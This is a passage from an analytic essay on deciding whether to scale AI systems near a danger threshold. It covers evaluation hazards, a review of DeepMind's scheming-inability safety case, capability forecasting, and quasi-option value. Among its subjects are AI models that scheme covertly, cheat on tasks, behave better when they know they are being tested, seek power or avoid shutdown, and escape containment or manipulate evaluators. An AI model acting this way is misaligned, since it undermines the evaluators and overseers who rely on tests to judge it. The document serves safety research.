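For AI models, even the first part is doubtful, because extra help can make a model worse. The training that Haroen and colleagues used, for example, damaged their models' reasoning. A model that fails with a large budget, many tools and extra training might succeed with fewer tools or no extra training, so testing it with everything at once does not cover every smaller combination.

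Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to cover the right kinds of stress. The company argued that a model working secretly against its developers could cause severe harm only if it had basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and could act covertly as well as the best humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit case, but concluded that the tests gave only weak evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use.

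One reason was that the company had not defined the system it was testing, so the reviewers could not tell whether it meant the model alone or the model with a scaffold, tools and long-term memory.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither case involved concealment, and the damage came from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary checks. A model could therefore fail every stealth test and still cause severe harm, because those tests don't cover harm that needs no concealment.

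*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the same safety case to rely mainly on controls and other safeguards. Many of the objections it lists would defeat an argument based only on the model's inability to do harm. One that remains unresolved is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model an ability to act covertly that it lacked when evaluators tested it. The paper says there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether. The developer would then have to prove that its safeguards can contain a model that may be capable of harm, instead of proving that the model is too weak to cause it.

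## Predicting the threshold from smaller models and easier tasks

A developer can avoid much of the hazard of testing by studying small models and easy tasks. A small model that fails at a dangerous task puts nobody at risk, and a large model is unlikely to do damage while solving an easy one. If the results follow a pattern, the developer can extrapolate it to more capable systems and harder tasks.

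Such a forecast can be a better choice than a direct test even if it is less accurate. In the worked example, a test that flagged 90% of dangerous systems but had an *h* of 2% was worth 1.6 after subtracting the hazard. A harmless forecast that flagged only 75%, with the same rate of false alarms, would be worth 2.6. The forecast could also be ready before the developer trained the larger model, when a direct test is not yet possible.

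### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use larger models and more text. The form that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use in *Small-Scale Experiments* is

loss = ε + *A*/*p*ᵃ + *B*/*d*ᵇ,

where *p* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *d* is the number of tokens in the training text, and ε is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to small models. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, and a developer increases parameters and text at the same rate, ten times as much computing power removes about 29% of the loss above ε.

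Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. It held over that range, but only after a long search for good training settings. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but it could not be detected when they tried only 4. Forecasts for much larger models diverged depending on which small models were sampled, because small models give only an imprecise estimate of ε. The small runs take relatively little compute, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

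A developer near the danger threshold needs to predict a model's abilities, and loss is only an indirect guide to them. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. Researchers can use this to compare two designs, but not to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

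### A task with 30 steps

Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model is equally reliable at each. If errors are independent, its chance of completing the attack is its reliability per step raised to the 30th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 97.5% | 47% |
| 99% | 74% |

A developer who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes at first. At 80% reliability per step, there is an 88% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. Yet halving the error rate per step three times takes the model from almost never succeeding to succeeding nearly half the time. Reliability per step is therefore the smooth quantity to extrapolate, and evaluators can measure it on weak models, one step at a time, without any model completing the attack.

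The forecast still has to be precise. If the developer predicts 95% reliability, the predicted chance of success is 21%, but the actual chance is 16% if the true reliability is 94% and 29% if it is 96%.

The error is larger when some steps are much harder than others. Suppose a model is 99% reliable at 29 of an attack's 30 steps but completes the remaining one only 1% of the time. Its average reliability is 95.7%, which would suggest a 27% chance of completing the attack, but the real chance is 0.7%. If the next model learns the missing step, the average rises by only about three points, while the chance of success rises to 74%. A developer therefore has to track the hardest step separately, and may not know in advance which step that is.

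### The debate about emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these are absent in small models and appear suddenly above a certain size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached that size, then improved sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tasks. Many benchmarks accept only an exact match with the expected answer, so a model gets no credit for coming closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts this formally. If a model's underlying score is *Z* and the benchmark records a success whenever *Z* exceeds a cutoff τ, the success rate can change sharply even though the distribution of *Z* shifts smoothly, as in the 30-step task.

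In 2024, Snell and colleagues tried to predict these jumps in ability. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and with more training data, it appears in even weaker ones. By measuring this shift in small models, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

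The survey also reports that the choice of metric explains only some of the jumps, because researchers have since found abrupt changes in smooth metrics and inside the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

Chance partly explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The share of successful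 models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump with some seeds and steady progress with others.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in 80 versions of a half-billion-parameter language model, each partly reset and then retrained on news articles and multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The others had learned it and scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The two groups were still distinct on a smooth metric. A model three times as large learned the format with every random seed.

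In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training, using models of five sizes with ten seeds each. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, but earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never acquired it. The jump came when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability.

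If one small model lacks a dangerous ability, another of the same size may still have it, so a developer should train several small models at each size and forecast the probability that a large model will have the ability. Even a developer who correctly forecasts that 30% of large models will have it, but trains only one, will be unsure whether that model does.

### Predicting performance on a single task

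*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a law that relates loss to average performance across many tasks, but left predicting performance on individual tasks to later work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of the 46 tasks from that study. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, moved up and down, showed no trend or jumped. Small changes in an experiment could also change how performance scaled. A benchmark of common-sense questions scaled cleanly in one set of experiments and erratically in another.

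More recent results are better. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue that the usual approach compounds errors because it predicts loss first and then performance from loss. They predicted performance directly from the training budget with a simple power law, which worked on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters. The power law requires a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, although they also give formulas for other ratios. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to extrapolate from earlier results. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

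An average like this is less reassuring for a developer worried about one dangerous ability. The average would also be 1.99 points if the errors were 1.3 points on 65 tasks and 47 points on the 66th. Tasks where performance jumps are the hardest to predict, and the 30-step example suggests that long attacks will often be among them.

### Warning signs inside a model

Researchers can also look for changes inside a model that come before an ability appears. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for such warning signs is retrospective, because researchers usually find the sign in a finished model and then trace it back through saved versions.

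Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made real forecasts, but only for small models. The forecasts again concerned the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B the next time A appears. This first requires a component that attends to the previous token. Howe measured how strongly this component had formed and raised an alarm when the measurement passed a fixed level.

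The main experiment used 45 very small models. Thirty had the same design and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 could not learn the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had one layer instead of two. Howe included these 15 to count false alarms.

The alarm came before the ability in all 30 models and never went off in the ten that had trained without repetition. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the abilities appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the jump roughly as it happened.

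Howe then publicly committed to the rule and tested it on new models. Each forecast was a range 300 steps wide. The range contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

The rule failed in a test that Howe designed to break it. In another artificial language, looking at the previous token was useful in itself, so the component formed even in models that could not learn to continue a sequence. All 10 of those models set off a false alarm. Howe fixed this by also requiring the model's behaviour to improve slightly at the same time. The combined rule had no false alarms in either kind of language, and in the misleading one it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

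The length of the warning also depends on how the model trains. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, the gap between alarm and ability grew by a factor of 2.27. A ratio predicted when the ability would appear better than a fixed number of steps did. Over 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at 1.19 times the time of the alarm, and a predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times held in all 5 new runs. If the same ratio applied to a large model that trained at a steady pace, an alarm on day 50 would leave enough time to pause training and tighten security, because the ability would probably appear around day 60, and almost certainly between days 55 and 68.

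Nobody knows whether it applies. Howe studied one ability with a precursor that researchers already understood, but most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Large developers also rarely train the same model many times or train versions that cannot acquire an ability, so they could not easily measure the false-alarm rate.

### Inferring ability from easy tasks

A developer that already has a near-threshold system can test it on easy tasks and use the results to estimate how it would perform on dangerous ones. Scores alone are of little use once several models solve every task, so *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked at how the models solved them.

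The study grouped models by the half-year of their release. A task counted as easy if the three best models of one half-year had all solved it. AI judges compared transcripts of newer and older models solving these easy tasks to estimate the newer models' ability on the remaining, harder tasks. The baseline used only scores, so it had to assume that each new model was as capable as the average older one.

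Across 16 models and four subjects, the judges' average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about 2.3. The method did well in coding and cybersecurity, and stayed accurate for models far better than any in the older group. In cybersecurity, hiding either the models' reasoning or their use of tools made the judges' error almost four times as large. This is a problem for outside evaluators, because companies often keep the reasoning private.

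The method failed badly in early 2025 with the release of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, the judges' squared error was 0.24 for ordinary models released in that half-year and 6.20 for reasoning models. The judges underestimated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's ability scale. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only halved the error, so the reasoning's unfamiliar style could not fully explain it.

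*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale using scores alone. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. Evaluators can therefore use a model's results on easy benchmarks to predict its scores on hard ones it has never attempted.

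The method's weak point is estimating the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. While every model scores near zero, researchers can't tell from the scores whether a benchmark is slightly or vastly too hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. For a dangerous task, this error would make the threshold look further away than it is. Forecasts over several years are also imprecise. Ho and colleagues extrapolated that by October 2028 the best models would complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

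When a person does harm with a model's help, the forecast has to account for the person too. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want evaluators to measure uplift, which is how well people do a task with the model divided by how well they do it without. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so they would do safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Such trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting new models' uplift from public benchmark scores and running trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a limit.

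Testing on a safe substitute for the dangerous task would save much time and avoid some hazard, but the suggested standard for a substitute is low. It would have to explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave almost 75% unexplained. The dangerous task may resemble the substitute even less than those tasks do.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Showing that a failure is rare takes many runs without one, because each run shows only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces the harmful answer. For a specific answer, researchers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without having the model write the answer, which removes most of the hazard.

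Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and extrapolate. The factor is 0.75 in the following made-up example.

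| Queries, *n* | *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

A test with 1,000 queries would probably show no harmful answers. But the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 20 attempts, and an attacker who finds that query can repeat it.

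Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Using 900 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also predicted how often models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does as an agent.

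The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and they assumed that later queries would be the same kind as those in the sample. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, so the sample may not represent their later queries. A model that recognises tests would also make the sample unrepresentative.

### When a new training method breaks the trend

Every forecast in this section assumes that the next system will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter. New methods can break that assumption, as the first reasoning models did in 2025. Even a new way of using existing models can break it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step.

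Howe found the same weakness in experiments on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The forecasting method that best avoided false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning in ordinary runs. It stopped working when Howe changed the training so that the size of the network's weights no longer tracked its progress. A cruder signal still gave warning but was more prone to false alarms in other experiments. Tuning a monitor to avoid false alarms in familiar conditions may therefore make it less useful in new ones.

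This is a serious problem because a new method is also a likely reason for a system to cross the danger threshold sooner than expected. In the worked example, suppose a harmless forecast flags 90% of dangerous systems that follow the trend but only 30% of those that are dangerous because of a new method. If all dangerous systems follow the trend, the forecast is worth 5.6. Its value falls by 1.2 for every 10 percentage points of dangerous systems that result from new methods instead. It remains better than the hazardous direct test, worth 1.6, until new methods account for a third of dangerous systems, and it is worth nothing when they account for just under half.

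### Recalibrating on intermediate models

The usual reply is that a developer doesn't have to extrapolate far. It can train a series of intermediate models, check each forecast against the next model, and correct the trend before going further. If forecasts are reliable across a fourfold increase in computing power, as in the work of Snell and colleagues, four such steps cover a hundredfold increase. Training trial models with a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of the final computing power adds a moderate cost, about a third of the final model's, and less if the developer would have trained some of them anyway.

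More importantly, the developer can try a new training method on small models first. The judges who underestimated reasoning models had only seen transcripts from ordinary ones. They recalibrated every six months, and were much more accurate on average once the comparison group included reasoning models. Outsiders had to wait for companies to release reasoning models, but the companies could have compared small reasoning models with small ordinary ones months earlier.

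Recalibration is less helpful if the new method works only at scale. Zhao and colleagues found that single-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, so tests on such models would not have indicated what deeper models could do. Even after the first reasoning models came out, the judges did no better than the baseline in mathematics in early 2026. Regular updates therefore make large errors less common but do not rule them out.

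The intermediate models also become more dangerous as they approach the final one, and, as in flutter testing, the most useful data may come from close to the danger. A model with a quarter of the final model's computing power may already be near the threshold, and testing it would then bring back the hazard the developer wanted to avoid. Recalibrating would then amount to expanding a safe set step by step, and the developer would again need a limit on how much can change between one model and the next.

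A developer at least knows when it has changed its training method. It should give the old trend little weight for the first large system trained with the new method until it has confirmed the trend on smaller models trained the same way. Without that confirmation, the developer in the worked example is back to a 20% chance of danger and has to choose between a hazardous test and holding.

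## The case for holding back

A developer that has no reliable forecast and only hazardous tests available can still hold back. Some AI safety writers favour holding back before anyone has located the threshold, because they fear that the first serious mistake could leave no chance to recover. Economists have a more general argument, dating from the 1970s, about when to postpone an irreversible decision.

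### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the safety argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of AI dangers. People usually solve hard technical problems by trial and error, but he argues that this stops working once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. One of his examples is a system that could break into other computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive to correct a fatal mistake with a system this capable. Yudkowsky concludes that they have to get everything important right on the "first critical try".

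He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, because they would find out which ideas work.

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot rely on practising with weaker systems. Training, he says, corrects a mistake only after the system has made it, so developers cannot wait for lethal behaviour to occur and then train it away. They have to train at a safe level and rely on good behaviour carrying over to a dangerous one. He also expects many problems to stay hidden until systems are dangerous. Testing a system too weak to deceive its developers, for example, will not reveal whether a stronger one would. Developers could try to provoke such problems early, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

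Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when its prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. This tentative result suggests that a model may behave better under test long before it could kill anyone, which gives researchers a chance to study the problem safely. That would only partly reassure Yudkowsky. His rough guess is that deliberate deception comes about halfway through the order in which problems appear, so about half of them would appear later.

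Some people who share his view would test a claim directly only if the test's expected benefit exceeded its expected harm. They believe that this is never true of directly testing whether a very capable system is lethal.

In the worked example, testing is not worthwhile if it is nearly as dangerous as scaling. Scaling a system that is above the threshold loses 100 on average. Testing it causes an accident with probability *h*, and an accident loses 1,000. When *h* is 10%, testing a dangerous system therefore loses as much on average as scaling it, so even a perfect test is no better than scaling without one. The imperfect test in the example is not worth running if *h* is above 8.5%, whatever the initial chance of danger.

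The danger of testing an AI system depends on how well it is contained. Testing a system that could escape from any test environment or manipulate its evaluators would carry much the same risk as using it.

Refusing direct tests also has a drawback. People who start with different estimates of the danger get no evidence from such tests that might bring them closer to agreement, so they are left campaigning for opposite policies. Indirect evidence can help, such as evidence on whether models go through a stage of clumsy, detectable deception before they become good at it.

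### Quasi-option value

The economists' argument applies to much smaller losses than extinction. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when its future value in its natural state is uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three found that the prospect of learning more makes an irreversible step less attractive now, because someone who has already taken the step can't use the new information. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

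Arrow and Fisher called this extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a two-period formula, which also works for a developer deciding whether to scale. Let *B*₁(1) be the benefit in the first period from scaling now, and *B*₁(0) the benefit from waiting. In the second period, the benefit is *B*₂(1, θ) if the developer has scaled by then and *B*₂(0, θ) if it has not, where θ is the unknown state of the world, such as whether the system is above the danger threshold. E means the average over the possible states. Scaling now is worth

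*S* = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)].

If the developer waits but learns nothing, it has to make one choice for all states, so waiting is worth

*W*₀ = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

If it learns the state before the second period, it can make the best choice for each state, and waiting is worth

*W*₁ = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

The quasi-option value is *W*₁ − *W*₀. It is never negative, because choosing separately for each state is at least as good as making one choice for all of them.

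### A two-period example

Suppose a developer that scales now gains 10 in the first period. In the second, it gains another 20 with probability 0.8 or loses 60 with probability 0.2, and nobody can undo the scaling. A developer that waits gains nothing in the first period but can still scale in the second.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Scale now | 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 14 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then scale | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 |
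| Wait, learn the state, scale only if it is safe | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |

Scaling at once is worth 14. Waiting is worth 4 if the developer ignores the prospect of learning and 16 if it takes that prospect into account, so the quasi-option value is 16 − 4 = 12. A developer that left this value out would scale at once instead of waiting.

The quasi-option value of 12 is the value of learning to a developer that has already decided to wait. A developer that is still free to scale gains only 2 from the chance to learn, because waiting to learn is worth 16 and scaling now is worth 14. If the research needed to learn the state lowers the payoff by 3, scaling now is the better choice, even though the quasi-option value is four times that amount. The 12 should not be added to the 16, which already includes it.

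Financial economists use a different measure, also called option value, which comes from Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that it measures the net value of waiting when learning is possible. In the example, this value is 2, the difference between 16 and 14.

A positive quasi-option value does not always justify waiting. In the example, if the immediate gain from scaling were 13 instead of 10, scaling now would be worth 17, more than waiting, although the quasi-option value would still be 12. The economist Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

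Estimates for real decisions are rare. Fisher and Hanemann made a partly hypothetical one for a mountain area in Mexico where researchers had found a perennial wild relative of maize. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the area would yield any benefit through a better crop. The expected future benefit was $3.1 billion a year from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it, and the quasi-option value was $0.33 billion. The quasi-option value would change the decision only if the immediate advantage of development were less than $0.33 billion.

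### How much the developer has to learn

In the example, the developer learns the state for certain, a level of certainty no present AI evaluation could provide. Suppose instead that waiting gives it a result as reliable as that of the test in the worked example, which flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 14, the same as scaling now. If the developer will learn either the state for certain or nothing, the chance of learning it must be at least 83% for waiting to match scaling now.

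*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) shows that quasi-option value, like the value of any test, is zero if nothing we could learn would change the decision. A developer under so much commercial pressure that it would scale up no matter what it learned gets 4 from waiting, however good its research is.

The case for waiting also depends on how irreversible the harm is. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extend the formula to several periods, using polluted lakes as their example. Trout may not return even after the water is clean, because another species has taken their place, and people may not know in advance when the damage will become permanent. In this version, people can learn something useful whichever choice they make first, so the correction in favour of caution is the value of information after the cautious choice minus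 its value after the less cautious one.

In the two-period example, the second of these values is zero, because scaling locks in the result. Suppose instead that the developer would also learn the state after scaling and could withdraw a dangerous system in time to avoid some of the loss. If withdrawal reduced the loss from 60 to 50, scaling now would be worth 16, the same as waiting. If it halved the loss, scaling now would be worth 20. A developer that relies on quasi-option value therefore has to show that most of the harm would be permanent, which is easier for published weights or a pandemic than for a service it can switch off.

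Waiting can also cause permanent losses. If rivals used the delay to take 3 of the later gain of 20, waiting and learning would be worth only 13.6, slightly less than scaling now.

### When the prospect of learning calls for less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined how far the irreversibility effect holds. If the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never favours the irreversible step, because it raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of the irreversible step unchanged. This is true whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

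The result is less reliable when people can take only part of the step. Epstein considered someone who divides their wealth between spending and saving, and will later learn more about the return on savings. Spending is irreversible, so the irreversibility effect suggests they should save more. But better information also lets people manage their savings better, which makes the future less worrying and gives them a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the prospect of better information leads people with relative risk aversion below 1 to save more, and people with relative risk aversion above 1 to spend more.

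Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar condition for pollution. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and part of what they consume today is still in the environment later. If *v* is the utility they get from consumption, the condition involves two measures:

- absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how strongly people dislike risk;
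- absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much they save to protect themselves against future risk.

Better information leads people to consume less now only if their absolute prudence, *P*, is at least twice their absolute risk aversion, *A*. With constant relative risk aversion γ, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (1 + γ)/*c* at consumption *c*, so γ must be at most 1. This is demanding because estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

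In the simulations with γ at 0.5, better information cut present consumption from 10 to 4. Adding the constraint that nobody could later remove the pollution faster than it decayed pushed consumption below 2. With γ at 2, better information raised consumption without this constraint. When the constraint applied, the two effects opposed each other, so consumption fell at some levels of information and rose at others.

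In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the original result. They argue that the condition Gollier and colleagues found is sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may still hold where the condition fails. They accept two exceptions but consider them special cases that are probably unimportant in practice.

Some AI decisions are matters of degree, such as how many people may use a model or how long its agents may run unsupervised. If the harm builds up gradually, a developer that expects better monitoring next year may reasonably allow somewhat more use today, because it can cut back later if the monitoring results are bad. Publishing a model's weights is much closer to all or nothing, and so is a step that might carry a system over the danger threshold. For these decisions, Epstein's first result supports waiting,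 provided the developer can learn without taking the step.

### Information that only scaling can produce

The formula assumes that the developer will learn the same amount whether or not it scales. Freeman questioned this assumption, as did Miller and Lad (1984) in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Sometimes only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil under the seabed to be worth extracting.

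This can reverse the result. If the developer in the example learns nothing by waiting, then waiting is worth only 4, while scaling immediately is worth 14.

Fisher and Hanemann accept the point in their 1985 paper, but doubt that it applies to most environmental decisions. The main uncertainty in these decisions is usually about the harm from development or the value of preservation, and people can study both without developing anything. For example, biologists can test a forest plant for medical uses without clearing the forest. The abstract of the published version, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), calls the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving, which strengthens the case for waiting.

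Even if developing the system is the only way to learn whether it is safe, a small amount of development may be enough. Suppose the developer in the example can learn this by scaling a tenth of the way. It gains 1 immediately and risks a tenth of the loss, then completes the scaling only if the system is safe. This plan is worth 1 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 6 = 15.8, which is better than scaling fully and almost as good as learning without scaling.

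The pilot is this attractive only because a tenth of the scaling carries a tenth of the harm. Near a danger threshold, a small step could cause none of the harm or all of it. If the pilot risked the full loss of 60, it would be worth only 5, less than scaling at once. To justify a pilot, the developer therefore needs a reason to think that the pilot is too small to cross the threshold, or that the developer could contain the harm if the pilot did cross it.

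Waiting can resolve only some of the uncertainty about AI. Researchers can use existing systems to study how to contain a model, or how well their tests detect sandbagging. But nobody can directly observe a larger model's abilities before someone trains it. If Yudkowsky is right that many problems will appear only in dangerous systems, developers will learn little about those problems by waiting, and the quasi-option value of waiting will be lower than advocates of a pause might hope.

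His argument can still justify holding, because it assumes a far greater loss. If the loss in the example were more than 130 instead of 60, scaling now would have a negative expected value, and holding would be better even if nobody learned anything. But the developer would have no reason to stop holding unless research or better safeguards changed the odds.

### A reason to delay

Quasi-option value is a reason to postpone an irreversible step, and it disappears once there is nothing more to learn. In the example, the developer that waits eventually scales in 80% of cases. Justifying a permanent ban requires a different argument, such as that the possible loss is so large that no realistic evidence could make the risk acceptable.

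Without a research programme, the hold in the example is worth 4. A developer that announces a hold should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, how soon, and which results would lead it to scale up.

A hold can also be worthwhile because it gives the developer time to make scaling safer. OpenAI's hold in August 2026 partly served this purpose, since it ended when the company had set new security and safety requirements. In the example, if the developer learned nothing by waiting but built safeguards that reduced the loss from 60 to less than 10, waiting would be worth more than 14. Halving the loss would not be enough, because waiting would then be worth only 10.

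The time available also depends on other developers. MIRI's list says that when the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will have the same ability two years later. These figures are rough guesses, but they explain why Yudkowsky thinks voluntary restraint by the leading companies only delays the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops worldwide. A developer that holds back alone with a two-year lead can benefit only from research that produces results within those two years. If the research takes longer, the developer also needs an agreement with its rivals.

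## Does surviving a step show how near the threshold is?

A developer that decides to advance must choose between one large step and many small ones. Small steps let the developer stop if something goes wrong before a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is the first thing to go wrong, small steps help only if surviving one reveals something about the next. Economists who study collapsing fisheries and melting ice sheets have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their answers depend on how they model the danger.

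### Thresholds and hazard rates

In an unknown-threshold model, catastrophe follows if and only if a system exceeds a fixed level that nobody knows. Once the system has reached a level without a catastrophe, that level is permanently safe. In a hazard-rate model, each level carries some chance of catastrophe per month, usually greater at higher levels, and a month without a catastrophe does not make the next month safer.

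The models differ most in the risk they give for a developer that holds at its current level. With a constant hazard of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is 11% after one year and 45% after five, and it approaches certainty if the developer holds forever. With an unknown threshold, holding adds no further risk, because the developer has already reached that level safely. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, considers the unknown threshold more realistic for natural resources, because in a hazard-rate model disaster eventually comes even if everyone stops polluting.

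*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines both kinds of danger in a model of an AI laboratory. State hazard builds up with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard with each unit of capability gained, however slowly the laboratory gains it. A pause stops only the step hazard, and slower progress adds months of state hazard without reducing the step hazard. Gan's scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of development at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If half of that hazard were state hazard and safety research achieved nothing, taking twice as long would raise the chance to 87.5%. In Gan's model, extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to improve protection.

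In simple hazard-rate models, the rate is known. If the developer doesn't know it, quiet months are evidence that it is low. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% a month. After a quiet year, the chance that it is 10% falls from 50% to 22%. Long records of clean test runs are useful for the same reason. But if the danger lies in crossing an unknown threshold, the developer learns nothing from another year at the same level.

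### What survival reveals

Diekert's main example is a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if people draw the water down too far. They know that their present use is safe, and the only way to learn more is to use more. If nothing happens, they learn that the higher level of use is safe too, but not how much closer they have come to the threshold. Diekert calls this "affirmative" learning.

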